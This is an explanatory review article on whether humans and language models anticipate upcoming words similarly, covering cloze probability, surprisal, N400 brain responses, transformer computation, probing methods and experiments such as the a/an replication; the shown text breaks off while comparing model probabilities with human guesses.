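# Do humans and language models anticipate upcoming words with similar representations?

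## What it means for a person or a model to expect a word

Linguistic prediction is the use of earlier words to anticipate later ones. For example, most English speakers finish the fragment "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly..." with "a kite". On reaching "fly", a reader may already expect a toy on a string, a noun phrase, or the specific word "kite", or may not anticipate any of these. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to estimate what comes next. At "fly", it computes a long list of numbers from the whole fragment and turns them into a probability for each piece of text that could follow. "A" should be among the most probable, but that doesn't show whether the list also contains information about "kite", which is two words ahead.

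For decades, most researchers doubted that readers predict much. Wong, Reichle and Veldre recount in *Prediction in reading* (2024) that guessing looked like wasted effort because a sentence can continue in endlessly many ways. Opinion began to shift in the late 1990s, and psychologists have since been able to compare people with language models. The comparison also interests some AI safety researchers. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that brains and computer programs settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If that is true, people might find it easier to understand how the programs work internally.

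### Measuring how expected a word is

The traditional measure comes from asking people. In a cloze task, participants read a fragment and give the first continuation that occurs to them. A word's cloze probability is the share who give that word:

cloze probability of *w* = people who answered *w* ÷ people who answered

For the kite sentence, *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) reports a probability of 86% for "a" after "fly" and 89% for "kite" after "fly a". The probability of "a kite" after "fly" is the product of the two, about 77%.

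Cloze data has the advantage of coming from people, but participants can take as long as they like to answer, while a reader's eye typically rests on a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds. Cloze is also imprecise for unlikely words, since with 50 participants no word can score between 0% and 2%. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, ask how much likelier "banana" is than "cassowary" after "I purchased a". Hardly anyone will volunteer either word, so reliable estimates for such comparisons could take millions of participants.

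A language model assigns some probability to every continuation, however odd, and researchers usually convert that probability into surprisal:

surprisal of *w* = −log₂ P(*w* | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits. A probability of 0.89 gives 0.17 bits, and 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. A drop from 2% to 1% therefore raises surprisal by as much as a drop from 100% to 50%. This means surprisal distinguishes between unlikely words that all score zero in a cloze task.

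Surprisal scores a word that has turned up. Entropy describes the uncertainty beforehand, and is the average surprisal of the possible words, each weighted by its probability:

entropy = −Σ P(*w*) log₂ P(*w*), summed over all possible next words

Suppose only four words could follow "fly a": "kite" with probability 0.5, "plane" with 0.25, and "drone" and "flag" with 0.125 each. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The entropy is the average of these surprisals weighted by probability, which is 1.75 bits whichever word comes next. It would be 2 bits if the four words were equally likely, and 0 if one word were certain.

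Entropy seems a more natural measure of anticipation than surprisal, since it depends only on the state before the word. Wong and colleagues note that it has been studied far less than surprisal and that evidence of its effect on readers is mixed. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which summary of the possible words a reader would be sensitive to. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, also use Rényi entropy, a family of measures that ranges from a count of the possible words to the surprisal of the most likely one. Ordinary entropy lies between these two.

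### The N400 and the instruments that record it

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes from large groups of neurons active in synchrony. A single recording is noisy, so researchers align many recordings to the moment a word appears and average them, which leaves the part of the signal that the word evokes.

One such response is the N400, a negative swing in voltage, largest over the centre and back of the head, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", where "socks" produced a larger N400 than "butter" did. The N400 also varies among sensible endings, shrinking as cloze probability rises. In the experiment by Nieuwland and colleagues, in which 334 people read sentences word by word, an increase from 0% to 100% cloze corresponded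 to a difference of about 2.2 microvolts at the noun.

Faces, emojis and environmental sounds also evoke an N400. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (Copeland and Payne, 2026) reports that most researchers think the N400 reflects how easily a person retrieves meaning from long-term memory. So although predictable words reduce the N400, it does not measure prediction itself.

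EEG measures the timing of brain activity precisely but locates it only roughly. Other common instruments balance timing and location differently, and Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Linguistics and human brain*.

| Method | What it records | Timing | Location | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Skull and scalp blur the source |
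| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Under a centimetre | Expensive, and weak for some orientations and for deep structures |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Voltage on the surface of the brain | Under a millisecond | Millimetres | Requires surgery, so only patients take part |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Blood oxygen | Seconds | Millimetres | Too slow to separate neighbouring words |

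The blood-oxygen signal that fMRI measures typically peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons respond. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, played people a 30-minute podcast of 5,113 words, or nearly three words a second. At that pace, the fMRI response to one word would peak at least 17 words later. fMRI can help show where the brain processes language, but it is a poor way to find out whether something happened before a particular word or just after it.

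ECoG, the method Goldstein and colleagues used, measures both the timing and location of brain activity well, but its coverage of the brain is limited. As *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* explains, safety limits how many electrodes a patient can have, and doctors place them according to clinical need. Goldstein and colleagues studied nine patients with epilepsy, and 1,106 of their 1,339 electrodes were in the left hemisphere.

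### How a model gets from text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models that write text are autoregressive, meaning that they estimate the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens so far, add one token to the text, and repeat. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

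The computation begins with a lookup. Each token has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for it, and at this stage "fly" has the same vector in "fly a kite" as in "a fly in the soup". The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier positions by taking a weighted average of what they contain, with weights that the model works out afresh for each text. A feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add to the existing vector and do not replace it, so the update in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is a plain sum:

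vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "fly" by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. A token whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

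By the upper layers, the vector above "fly" reflects the breeze and the boy as well as the verb. It has become a contextual embedding, which depends on the preceding text. Older methods such as GloVe and word2vec produce only static embeddings, which are fixed for each word. Context can lead a model to assign most of the probability to one word. After the words "threw down some cookies to try to entice the" in the podcast from Goldstein and colleagues' study, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, a surprisal of about 0.3 bits. Attention differs from human memory in that a transformer's record of earlier words within its context window does not fade, as Oh and Linzen point out, while readers forget.

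Language models predict tokens, which complicates calculating the probability of a word. A rare word may be split into several tokens, whose probabilities are multiplied and whose surprisals are added. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give the word a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits. Finding where the word ends is harder. Models in the GPT family mark the space at the start of a token, so the end of a word is only clear from the next token. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many recent linguistic studies had done this calculation incorrectly, and that correcting it changed measured results.

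Splitting words into fragments is a bigger problem for entropy, because nobody can sum over every word the fragments might spell. The usual shortcut is to calculate entropy over the first token only, which underestimates it. Clark and colleagues instead had GPT-2 generate 512 whole words at each point and averaged their surprisals. The gap between the two methods was wider for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so the shortcut also distorts comparisons between kinds of word.

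### Features, probes and what they can show

A model's activations come without labels. To find out what they contain, researchers may look for features, which are directions or single units that respond to one identifiable thing, such as a word or a sound. They may also train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a chosen property out of the activations. To test for "kite" at the word "fly", one could record activations at the same point in thousands of fragments, train a probe to predict the word two places later, and check its accuracy on new fragments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in such work between 2016 and 2019, which found many kinds of information in activations, and urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information.

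Probe results need careful interpretation because a probe can succeed without detecting the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may instead detect which word is present and get the category right because particular words tend to be nouns or verbs. The kite probe has the same weakness. "Breezy" and "fly" often occur near "kite", so a probe could predict "kite" from traces of those earlier words, even if the model has no representation of "kite" itself.

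A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in pictures, using patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the picture that held the objects, yet patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a milder version of this mismatch in a language model that judged statements true or false. Many of the features the probe relied on most had little influence on the model's judgment, though some features mattered to both.

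Analyses of brain recordings have the same limitation. A regression that predicts brain activity from word embeddings (an encoding model) can show that the activity carries information about a word, but not that the brain uses that information.

### Three meanings of "prediction"

Copeland and Payne distinguish predictability, a property of the text, from prediction, something a reader does. "Kite" is predictable in its sentence even if the reader predicted nothing. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing the two. The word "prediction" also has at least three uses.

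In the weakest sense, expecting a word means processing it more easily because it is probable. When a sentence makes "kite" predictable, readers skip the word more often, look at it more briefly if they don't skip it, and show a smaller N400. Pre-activation is a stronger sense, in which some features of the word's meaning, grammar or form are already active before it arrives. Planning is stronger still, because the expected word also influences the words before it. For example, a poet who has decided to end a line on "kite" chooses the earlier words to lead to it. Studies of models divide planning into forward planning, where an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce it, and backward planning, where the representation also shapes the words leading up to it.

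Ease of processing is poor evidence for pre-activation because easy integration could also explain it. Integration is the work of fitting a word into the meaning of the sentence so far. Once the reader knows there is a breeze and a boy with something to fly, "kite" fits readily, even if the reader had not anticipated it. Both accounts predict a smaller N400 at "kite", so Nieuwland and colleagues treat the effect of cloze on the noun as necessary but not sufficient for their argument about pre-activation.

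Eye movements happen sooner, but they don't settle the question either. Readers take in some of the next word from the edge of vision before they look at it directly, so a reader who skips "kite" may have partly seen it. Listeners can also use postdiction, which means working out a word from what comes after it. In an example from *Uses of Linguistic Context in Speech Listening*, someone hears that a friend's gift was an adorable something, but misses the noun. They then hear that it loves chasing squirrels and work out that it was a puppy.

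Both processes may well contribute. *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* proposes that the N400 combines the activation of a word's meaning, which tracks predictability, with a separate process of integration, which tracks plausibility, and that the effects of predictability come first. Surprisal theory offers another explanation, in which a word's difficulty is the effort of revising the probabilities of all possible continuations, with no need for a separate act of predicting "kite". So when a model's surprisal matches people's reading times, we cannot tell from the match which of these explanations is correct.

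Better evidence has to come from before the word appears. Experimenters have looked for it in brain activity recorded before a word begins, and in readers' responses to "a" and "an", because the choice between them depends on the next sound. Researchers who accept pre-activation disagree about its form. On the older view, a reader commits to one word and should have more difficulty if it doesn't appear. On the graded view, context partly activates many candidates at once, and a wrong one causes no extra difficulty. Wong and colleagues lean towards the graded view, but allow that readers with enough time and resources may also commit to a specific word. Eye-tracking studies have found little sign that wrong guesses make reading harder, which fits this position.

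The same doubt does not arise about a language model's next token, because the model is built to compute probabilities for that token before it appears. Researchers have not settled how much information the model's activations carry about words further ahead, or whether that information has any effect.

### Four kinds of resemblance

A person and a model could resemble each other at "fly" in four ways, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

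A person and a model have the *same expectations* if they give similar probabilities to the words that could come next. This concerns only their outputs. A printed table of cloze responses would match human expectations perfectly, but it contains nothing one could call a concept of a kite.

A person and a model have the *same information* about an upcoming word if an observer could work out the same facts about the word from either one's state before it appears. For instance, the observer might be able to tell that the word will be "kite", or at least that it will name a light object that flies. Researchers test for this with probes in models and with analyses of brain recordings in people.

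Having the *same code* is a stricter condition. Two telephone directories, one sorted by name and the other by number, contain the same information but organise it differently. For a shared code, the patterns of activity in the model and the brain have to correspond. If "kite" lies near "balloon" and far from "mortgage" in the model's activations, it should do so in the brain's activity too, and a translation between the two that is fitted on some words should also work for others. This test becomes less strict as the translation is given more freedom.

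Two representations have the *same use* if they affect later processing in the same way. In a reader, activating "kite" in advance might speed up recognition of the word. In a model, it might make "kite" more probable later on, change the words in between, or have no effect. Researchers can test this in a model by altering its activations and observing the result. Claims about use are much harder to test in people, because researchers have no comparably precise way to alter a healthy person's expectation of a single word.

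Even within one study, some of the four can hold while others do not. Goldstein and colleagues argue that brains and models share three computational principles, including continuous next-word prediction, but state that their internal mechanisms differ.

The human and model studies also tend to examine different tasks. Most human experiments test comprehension, in which people read or hear words chosen by someone else, while most studies of planning in models examine generation, in which the model produces the words itself. A transformer runs the same computation for both tasks, but people may not. However, some psychologists propose that readers predict partly by covertly using their speech production system, and the cloze task, in which participants supply a word of their own, already involves some production. The closest human parallel to a model planning a rhyme is a person composing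 a verse, and an N400 recorded from someone reading about a kite is only indirect evidence about that kind of planning.

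## Experiments on what readers and listeners activate in advance

Psychologists have looked for pre-activation at several levels of detail, from the kind of thing a word will name to its exact sound or spelling. The results are less consistent at the more detailed levels.

### Eye movements towards pictures

People tend to look at things they expect to hear about. In *Incremental interpretation at verbs* (1999), Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed participants a picture of a boy with a cake and several inedible objects, such as a toy train. A recorded voice then said either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". After "eat", participants typically looked at the cake before the word "cake" began. After "move", which could apply to any of the objects, they typically looked at the cake only after the word "cake" had begun.

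*Prediction involves two stages* (Corps, Brooke and Pickering, 2022) used the same method to track how an expectation develops. Participants heard a man or a woman say "I would like to wear the nice..." while they looked at pictures of a tie, a dress, a drill and a hairdryer. When they heard "wear", they looked at both the tie and the dress, and only later favoured the one that suited the speaker's gender. Corps and colleagues concluded that people start with quick associations, such as that between wearing and clothes, and then use other knowledge to narrow the options.

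The weakness of these experiments is that they use pictures. Nieuwland and colleagues point out that a participant who can see a cake may already have activated the word for it, so that "eat" only re-activates it. The picture also reduces the task to a choice between a few objects. Participants could look at the cake because it is the only edible thing there, without expecting the word "cake". By contrast, a reader who gets to "fly a" has no kite in view and has to retrieve one from memory.

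### Unexpected words that resemble the expected one

In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (1999), Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas used only text. Participants read about people who wanted a hotel to look more like a tropical resort, so they planted rows of something along the driveway. The obvious ending is "palms". Some participants instead read "pines", another kind of tree, and others read "tulips". Hardly anyone would predict either word, but "pines" produced a smaller N400 than "tulips" did. Federmeier and Kutas proposed that the story had activated features of palms, many of which pines share.

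The experiment contained evidence against the explanation that pines are easier to integrate simply because they fit the story better than tulips. Some stories pointed strongly to one word and others only weakly. Raters found words like "pines" less plausible in the strong contexts, yet these words produced a smaller N400 there than in the weak ones. If the N400 depended only on plausibility, it should have been larger in the strong contexts. Copeland and Payne take the result to mean that strong contexts also activate information related to the expected word. The evidence is still somewhat indirect because the N400 only occurs once the unexpected word is on the screen, as Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023) observe in *Dissociating the pre-activation of word meaning and form during sentence comprehension*.

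### Whether readers expect "a" or "an"

Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Marta Kutas moved the test one word earlier, in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* (2005). English speakers say "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A reader who expects "kite", and has activated its sound, should therefore expect "a" and find "an" slightly surprising. The two articles mean the same thing, so neither is harder to fit into the meaning of the sentence. Any difference in the response to them should come from an expectation about the noun. (Researchers have since used the same choice to test whether language models plan ahead.)

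Thirty-two participants read 80 sentences that continued with either a more expected or a less expected phrase, such as "a kite" or "an airplane". As expected, the N400 to the noun shrank as the noun's cloze probability rose. The N400 to the article also shrank as the article's cloze probability rose. DeLong and colleagues concluded from the article result that readers activate the sounds of upcoming words, and that they activate each candidate in proportion to its probability. The paper had 766 citations by the time of the 2018 replication.

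Its statistics were fragile, though. DeLong and colleagues sorted the data into ten groups by cloze probability, averaged the N400 within each group, and correlated the ten averages with cloze. At one central electrode the correlation was 0.68, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.92. The lowest group contained 37.5% of the data and the highest about 4%, yet they counted equally in the correlation. Nieuwland and colleagues also report that DeLong's team had found no significant correlation at the article in at least three unpublished datasets.

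For the replication, nine British laboratories each tested at least as many people as the original study had, and registered their analyses in advance. They used the original sentences with small changes for British readers. When they repeated the original analysis, no laboratory found a significant article effect in the expected direction at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had reported one. Two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. A second analysis used every individual reading instead of averages:

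| Word | Change in N400 from 0% to 100% cloze | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noun ("kite") | 2.22 microvolts | 1.76 to 2.69 |
| Article ("a") | 0.29 microvolts | −0.08 to 0.67 |

Nieuwland and colleagues estimated from the graphs in the 2005 paper that the original article effect was about 1.25 microvolts, well above the range they found.

A small article effect could still exist. Further analysis of the replication data put the probability that the effect was greater than zero at roughly 80 to 90%. However, the voltages already differed by 0.16 microvolts before the article appeared, when participants had read the same words regardless of which article came next. That difference can only be noise, and some of the 0.29-microvolt article effect may be noise as well. When the researchers corrected for the voltage over the preceding half-second, the article effect fell to 0.14 microvolts.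 Participants did know the "a/an" rule, since phrases such as "an kite" produced a clear response in a follow-up test.

DeLong and colleagues replied that the replication differed from their study in two ways. They had applied the half-second correction in 2005 but left it out of the paper. The effect still doesn't appear with that correction, as the 0.14 figure shows. Their study also included filler sentences, and the replication didn't. Without fillers, participants may notice that every sentence contains an article and a noun, and start guessing deliberately. But deliberate guessing should make an article effect easier to find, so Nieuwland and colleagues think the missing fillers strengthen their conclusion, if anything.

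Researchers also disputed which scale to use for cloze probability. In an unpublished commentary, Yan and colleagues reanalysed the replication data using the logarithm of cloze probability, which is close to using surprisal. They found a small but statistically significant article effect (p = 0.015). Nieuwland and colleagues object that the logarithm also enlarges the spurious difference before the article. It also gives great weight to articles that nobody produced in the cloze task, and the task cannot measure how unlikely those are. Without those articles, the effect changes direction.

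The best evidence for a real effect comes from pooling experiments. Nicenboim, Vasishth and Rösler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, tested 120 readers of German, in which some articles reveal the gender of the noun. Their own results were inconclusive, but combining them with public data from the recent replication attempts showed a fairly clear but very small effect in the expected direction. The pooled data mixes articles that depend on sound with articles that depend on gender, so it is better evidence that readers expect something about the noun than that they expect its sound.

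Even a reader who firmly expects "kite" might not react to "an", because the sentence could continue with "an old kite". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which is a noun only 33% of the time in large collections of English text. The article is so poor a cue to which noun is coming that a reader who meets "an" may just expect "kite" a little later. If the N400 changes only when readers revise the meaning they expect, it would not change at the article. The failure to replicate is therefore evidence against the claim that readers routinely predict the sound of the very next word, but weaker evidence about whether they expect a kite.

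Grammatical gender makes a better test, because a Spanish article has to agree with its noun even when other words come between them. A reader who expects a feminine noun and sees the masculine "el" has to abandon that prediction. Several experiments in Spanish and Dutch have found that brain responses change at words whose gender doesn't match the expected noun, which suggests that readers activate a noun's gender along with its meaning. But the type of response varies between studies, and Nieuwland and colleagues note that these responses have appeared only when the noun was very predictable.

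### Brain activity before the word appears

Researchers examine brain activity in the gap before the next word to observe an expectation more directly than the N400 allows, because the reader has nothing new to integrate then. Nobody knows what pattern "kite" produces in an EEG recording, but researchers can test whether two recordings are alike. For example, a person might read two sentences on different subjects that both lead to "kite", and another that leads to "piano". If the reader activates something specific to the expected word, brain activity before the last word should be more similar for the two "kite" sentences than for a "kite" sentence and the "piano" sentence. Representational similarity analysis tests this by correlating the signals from all the sensors between pairs of sentences.

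In *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018) used MEG to measure readers' brain activity before the last word of a sentence. Activity was more similar between two sentences when both led readers to expect "baby" than when one led them to expect "baby" and the other "rose". Because the repeated word has the same meaning and the same form, the experiment couldn't show whether readers had activated its meaning, its form, or both.

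Wang, Wlotko and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Evidence for the Prediction of Animacy Features during Language Comprehension*, tested whether people anticipate a very general part of a noun's meaning, whether it is animate. After "they cautioned the", the noun should name a person, and after "they unfolded the", it should name an object. People and animals share more features with one another than objects do, so if people anticipate animacy, brain activity should be more similar across sentences with verbs like "cautioned". It was, at about half a second before the noun, in both MEG recordings from 32 people and EEG recordings from 72. The verbs' own meanings don't explain this result, because the verbs like "cautioned" were slightly less similar to one another than the verbs like "unfolded".

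The effect was just as large when the context did not suggest a particular noun (on average, 22% of people gave the same noun in a cloze task) as when it did (68%). So readers seem able to expect a kind of thing, such as something animate, without expecting a specific word. *Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language comprehension* (2023) reports a similar result in Chinese, where a short word called a classifier comes before the noun and can indicate whether it is animate. In the English experiment, though, participants may have paid unusual attention to animacy, because half the scenarios ended with the wrong kind of noun, as in "they cautioned the drawers", and participants had to judge whether each scenario made sense.

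The 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues used words with two meanings to separate meaning from form. A sentence about depositing a check leads readers to expect "bank", and one about paying for college leads them to expect "loan", which is related in meaning but looks different. A sentence about the muddy sides of a river also leads them to expect "bank", but in a sense unrelated to money. Thirty-three people read 84 such sets of sentences, in which an average of 88% of people agreed on the last word. No participant saw the same ambiguous word twice, so they couldn't recognise it from an earlier sentence. Pairs like "bank" and "loan" produced more similar brain activity than unrelated pairs from 391 to 309 milliseconds before the last word appeared. For the two senses of "bank", this happened later, from 53 to 8 milliseconds before the word.

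Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect of meaning could arise without prediction, since sentences about the same topic, such as money, may resemble each other whatever the reader expects. They repeated the comparison using unrelated pairs whose second-to-last words were as similar in meaning as those in the related pairs, and the effect remained. They also found no significant difference between related and unrelated pairs before the second-to-last word, although a difference caused by the general topic should probably have appeared by then.

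Angulo-Chavira, Castellón-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*, tested the order of the two effects without relying on ambiguous words. They had 31 Spanish speakers read 94 sentences with highly predictable endings, and compared brain activity between every pair of sentences. They estimated separately how much the similarity in activity depended on the expected words having related meanings, having similar spellings, or being the same word. Meaning again came before form, but by about 16 milliseconds rather than 300. Form had a second effect shortly before the word appeared. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment overestimated the delay because people process ambiguous words more slowly.

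| Experiment | Time per word | What the expected words shared | Time before the word when activity was more similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 1,000 ms | Identity | 880 to 485 ms |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 550 ms | Animacy | 571 to 501 ms (MEG); 680 to 588 and 570 to 464 ms (EEG) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 700 ms | Meaning | 391 to 309 ms |
| | | Form | 53 to 8 ms |
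| Angulo-Chavira and colleagues, 2025 | 800 ms for the last three words | Meaning | 672 to 657 ms |
| | | Form | 650 to 644 and 121 to 103 ms |
| | | Identity | 650 to 641, 634 to 614 and 40 to 33 ms |

In all the experiments, brain activity before a word carried information about it, but the timing differed. Some of the effects were very brief, such as the early form effect in the 2025 study, which lasted 6 milliseconds. The researchers in that study had also filtered out activity faster than 30 cycles per second, so a gap of 16 milliseconds is only about half a cycle of the fastest activity left in the recordings. The order of the meaning and form effects is therefore less certain than their existence.

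A more general objection is that the words appeared too slowly. In the 2018 experiment, each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 800. Someone who reads "the boy went outside to fly a" and then waits most of a second has time to guess the ending deliberately. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues accept part of this objection. At a normal speed, their participants would have read about three words in the 800 milliseconds they spent on one, and the late form effect might not occur in natural reading. The animacy result is less vulnerable because it came from a faster experiment and didn't depend on having a specific word to guess, but that experiment still allowed 550 milliseconds per word, more than twice as long as a reader's eye usually rests on one. Recordings of people listening to stories avoid the artificial pauses, but researchers have much less control over the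 sentences.

Another signal before the word is the semantic readiness potential, a slow negative voltage. *Neural Correlates of Semantic Prediction and Resolution in Sentence Processing* (2017) describes it as building up before predictable words but not before unpredictable ones. A follow-up, *Correlated Brain Indexes of Semantic Prediction and Prediction Error*, used words for animals and tools. In the last 150 milliseconds before a predictable word, the voltage averaged −1.39 microvolts for animals and −1.48 for tools. In less predictable sentences it was close to zero.

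People might produce a slow voltage like this whenever they are ready for something important. The 2017 study addressed this by comparing words for face actions with words for hand actions. The source of the signal differed between the two, and in each case it included the part of the brain's movement and touch areas that corresponds to the face or the hands. General alertness would not easily explain that difference. But the difference is between broad categories of meaning, so it doesn't show that readers had a particular word in mind.

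### Expecting the sound or spelling of a word

John Connolly and Natalie Phillips reported in 1994 that a mismatch between expected and heard sounds produces its own brain response. After "Don caught the ball with his", their listeners expected "hand". The word "glove" makes sense there but sounds different, and it produced an early negative voltage, called the phonological mismatch negativity, without an N400. In "The gambler had a streak of bad luggage", "luggage" makes no sense but starts like the expected "luck", and it produced only an N400. Connolly and Phillips inferred that listeners compare incoming sounds with the sounds they expect before they process the meaning.

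Poulton and Nieuwland (2022), in *Can You Hear What's Coming?*, tried to replicate the early brain response that had been taken as a sign of phonological prediction. They tested 48 Dutch listeners, more than double the number in previous studies. Participants heard, for example, that a florist had delivered a beautiful bouquet, the predictable word, or a beautiful horn or barrel. Unpredictable words produced a more negative voltage from 150 to 250 milliseconds after they began. But this effect was spread over the scalp in much the same way as the N400 effect from 300 to 500 milliseconds, which suggests that it was just the start of the N400. They say their result counts against using the early response as a sign of phonological prediction, but not against phonological prediction itself.

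Other experimenters have adapted the design of the palms and pines experiment. In *Predicting form and meaning* (2016), Aine Ito and colleagues had people read, for example, about a student on the way to borrow something from a library. The last word was "book", which most people would expect, or else "hook", "page" or "sofa". If readers have activated the spelling or sound of "book", then "hook" should be easier to process than "sofa". When a new word appeared every 500 milliseconds, "page" produced a smaller N400 than "sofa", but "hook" did not. When a new word appeared every 700 milliseconds, "hook" also produced a smaller N400 than "sofa", but only in sentences with the most predictable endings.

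One explanation is that predicting form through the speech production system takes time and effort. DeLong and colleagues later found an effect of form at both speeds using different sentences, as Sala, Vespignani and colleagues (2025) recount in *In the Words of Others*. They proposed that activation spreads automatically from an expected word to others that resemble it, which would take less time. The two explanations are compatible, since people could have a fast, imprecise way of predicting and a slower, optional one.

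Sala and colleagues tested whether listeners adjust the sounds they expect to the person speaking. Forty-eight Italians read the start of a sentence and, after a pause of 930 milliseconds, heard its last word in a native or foreign accent. In half the trials, they saw a picture of the speaker's face and knew which accent to expect. The N400 differed more between predictable and unpredictable words when participants had seen the face, which could mean that they had prepared for a particular pronunciation. The brain responses were more complicated than the researchers had expected, and differed between the two accents.

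Eye movements also offer some support. A listener who expects a certain word might glance at a picture of something with a similar name before the word is spoken. Individual experiments have given conflicting results, but Sala and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis by Ito that found a small, reliable effect. So people do seem to activate some of a word's form in advance under favourable conditions, but it is much less clear that they do when the context is weaker or the words come at an ordinary pace.

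### Whether prediction takes effort

In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, Schuckart, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether distracted readers benefit from predictable words as much as attentive readers do, as they would if prediction were automatic and effortless. Their 175 participants, aged 18 to 85, read German newspaper articles one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word. The words appeared in different colours, and in some blocks participants also had to notice when a word's colour matched that of the previous word, or of the word two places back. The researchers calculated each word's surprisal with GPT-2 and measured how strongly it affected reading time.

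People read surprising words more slowly, and the second task weakened this effect. For participants of average age, the estimates imply that the effect fell by about 64% when they compared each word's colour with that of the previous word, and by about 74% when they compared it with that of the word two back. A replication with another 96 people gave the same main result. When participants were only reading, surprisal slowed older people more than younger people, and the second task also reduced the effect more for older people.

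Schuckart and colleagues conclude that linguistic prediction draws on the same limited mental resources as other demanding tasks. However, they took their measurements after each word appeared, so distraction might have weakened integration instead. Participants also understood less of what they read, with correct answers to questions about the articles falling from 93% to 80% and then 73%. The researchers used GPT-2 to calculate surprisal from only the two preceding words, which would include "fly a" but not the earlier mention of the breeze, so the study mostly concerns predictions from the immediate context. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that readers always benefit equally from predictability.

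The evidence that people activate meaning in advance is strong because it comes from methods with different weaknesses. Visible pictures cannot explain the N400 to "pines", and activity that precedes a word cannot result from integrating that word. There is reasonable evidence that readers also activate grammatical gender when a noun is highly predictable, but nobody has shown that they routinely activate a word's exact sound or spelling. A language model always assigns probabilities to specific tokens, while a person at the same point in the sentence may expect only a general meaning, such as something light that flies.

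## Model probabilities compared with human guesses, reading and brain responses

To test whether people and models have the same expectations, researchers can ask readers to guess the next word and compare their answers with a model's probabilities. This task requires an exact word, although readers may often expect only a general meaning. Researchers can also test whether words with low model probabilities slow readers down or produce a larger N400 brain response.

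### Guessing the next word

Goldstein and colleagues gave a transcript of the podcast to a separate group of 50 people. Participants saw ten words at a time and typed the word they thought came next. The window then moved forward by one word to show the correct answer, and they guessed again, through all 5,113 words. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the", the most common word in the story. For about 600 words, more than 70% of participants guessed correctly, and over a third of those words were nouns or verbs.

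GPT-2's probability for each word had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of people who guessed it. GPT-2's most probable word was also the most common human guess 49.1% of the time. Both were correct for 27.6% of the words, some of which almost any method would get right. For another 21.5%, they agreed on a word that turned out to be wrong. These shared mistakes are better evidence of similar expectations, because they can't be explained by the word that actually came next in the story.

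The correlation depended on how much text GPT-2 received. It was 0.46 with two preceding words and levelled off at 0.79 with about 100. GPT-2 and the participants also had similar levels of confidence. When either gave a word a probability above 40%, that word was correct more than 95% of the time.

The correlation of 0.79 covers only the words that actually came next. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) covers every answer people gave, using 3,085 sentence fragments with at least 100 answers each. It tests Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five predictions from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) were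 "swarm", "bee", "colony" and two fragments that probably begin "hive" and "wasp". The top five from a model with 160 million parameters included "new" and "pest".

Larger models matched people's answers better, but even the best model's probabilities correlated with cloze probability at only about 0.49. The models also gave the human answers too little probability. The best model typically gave a probability of about 0.25 to a word that three quarters of people supplied.

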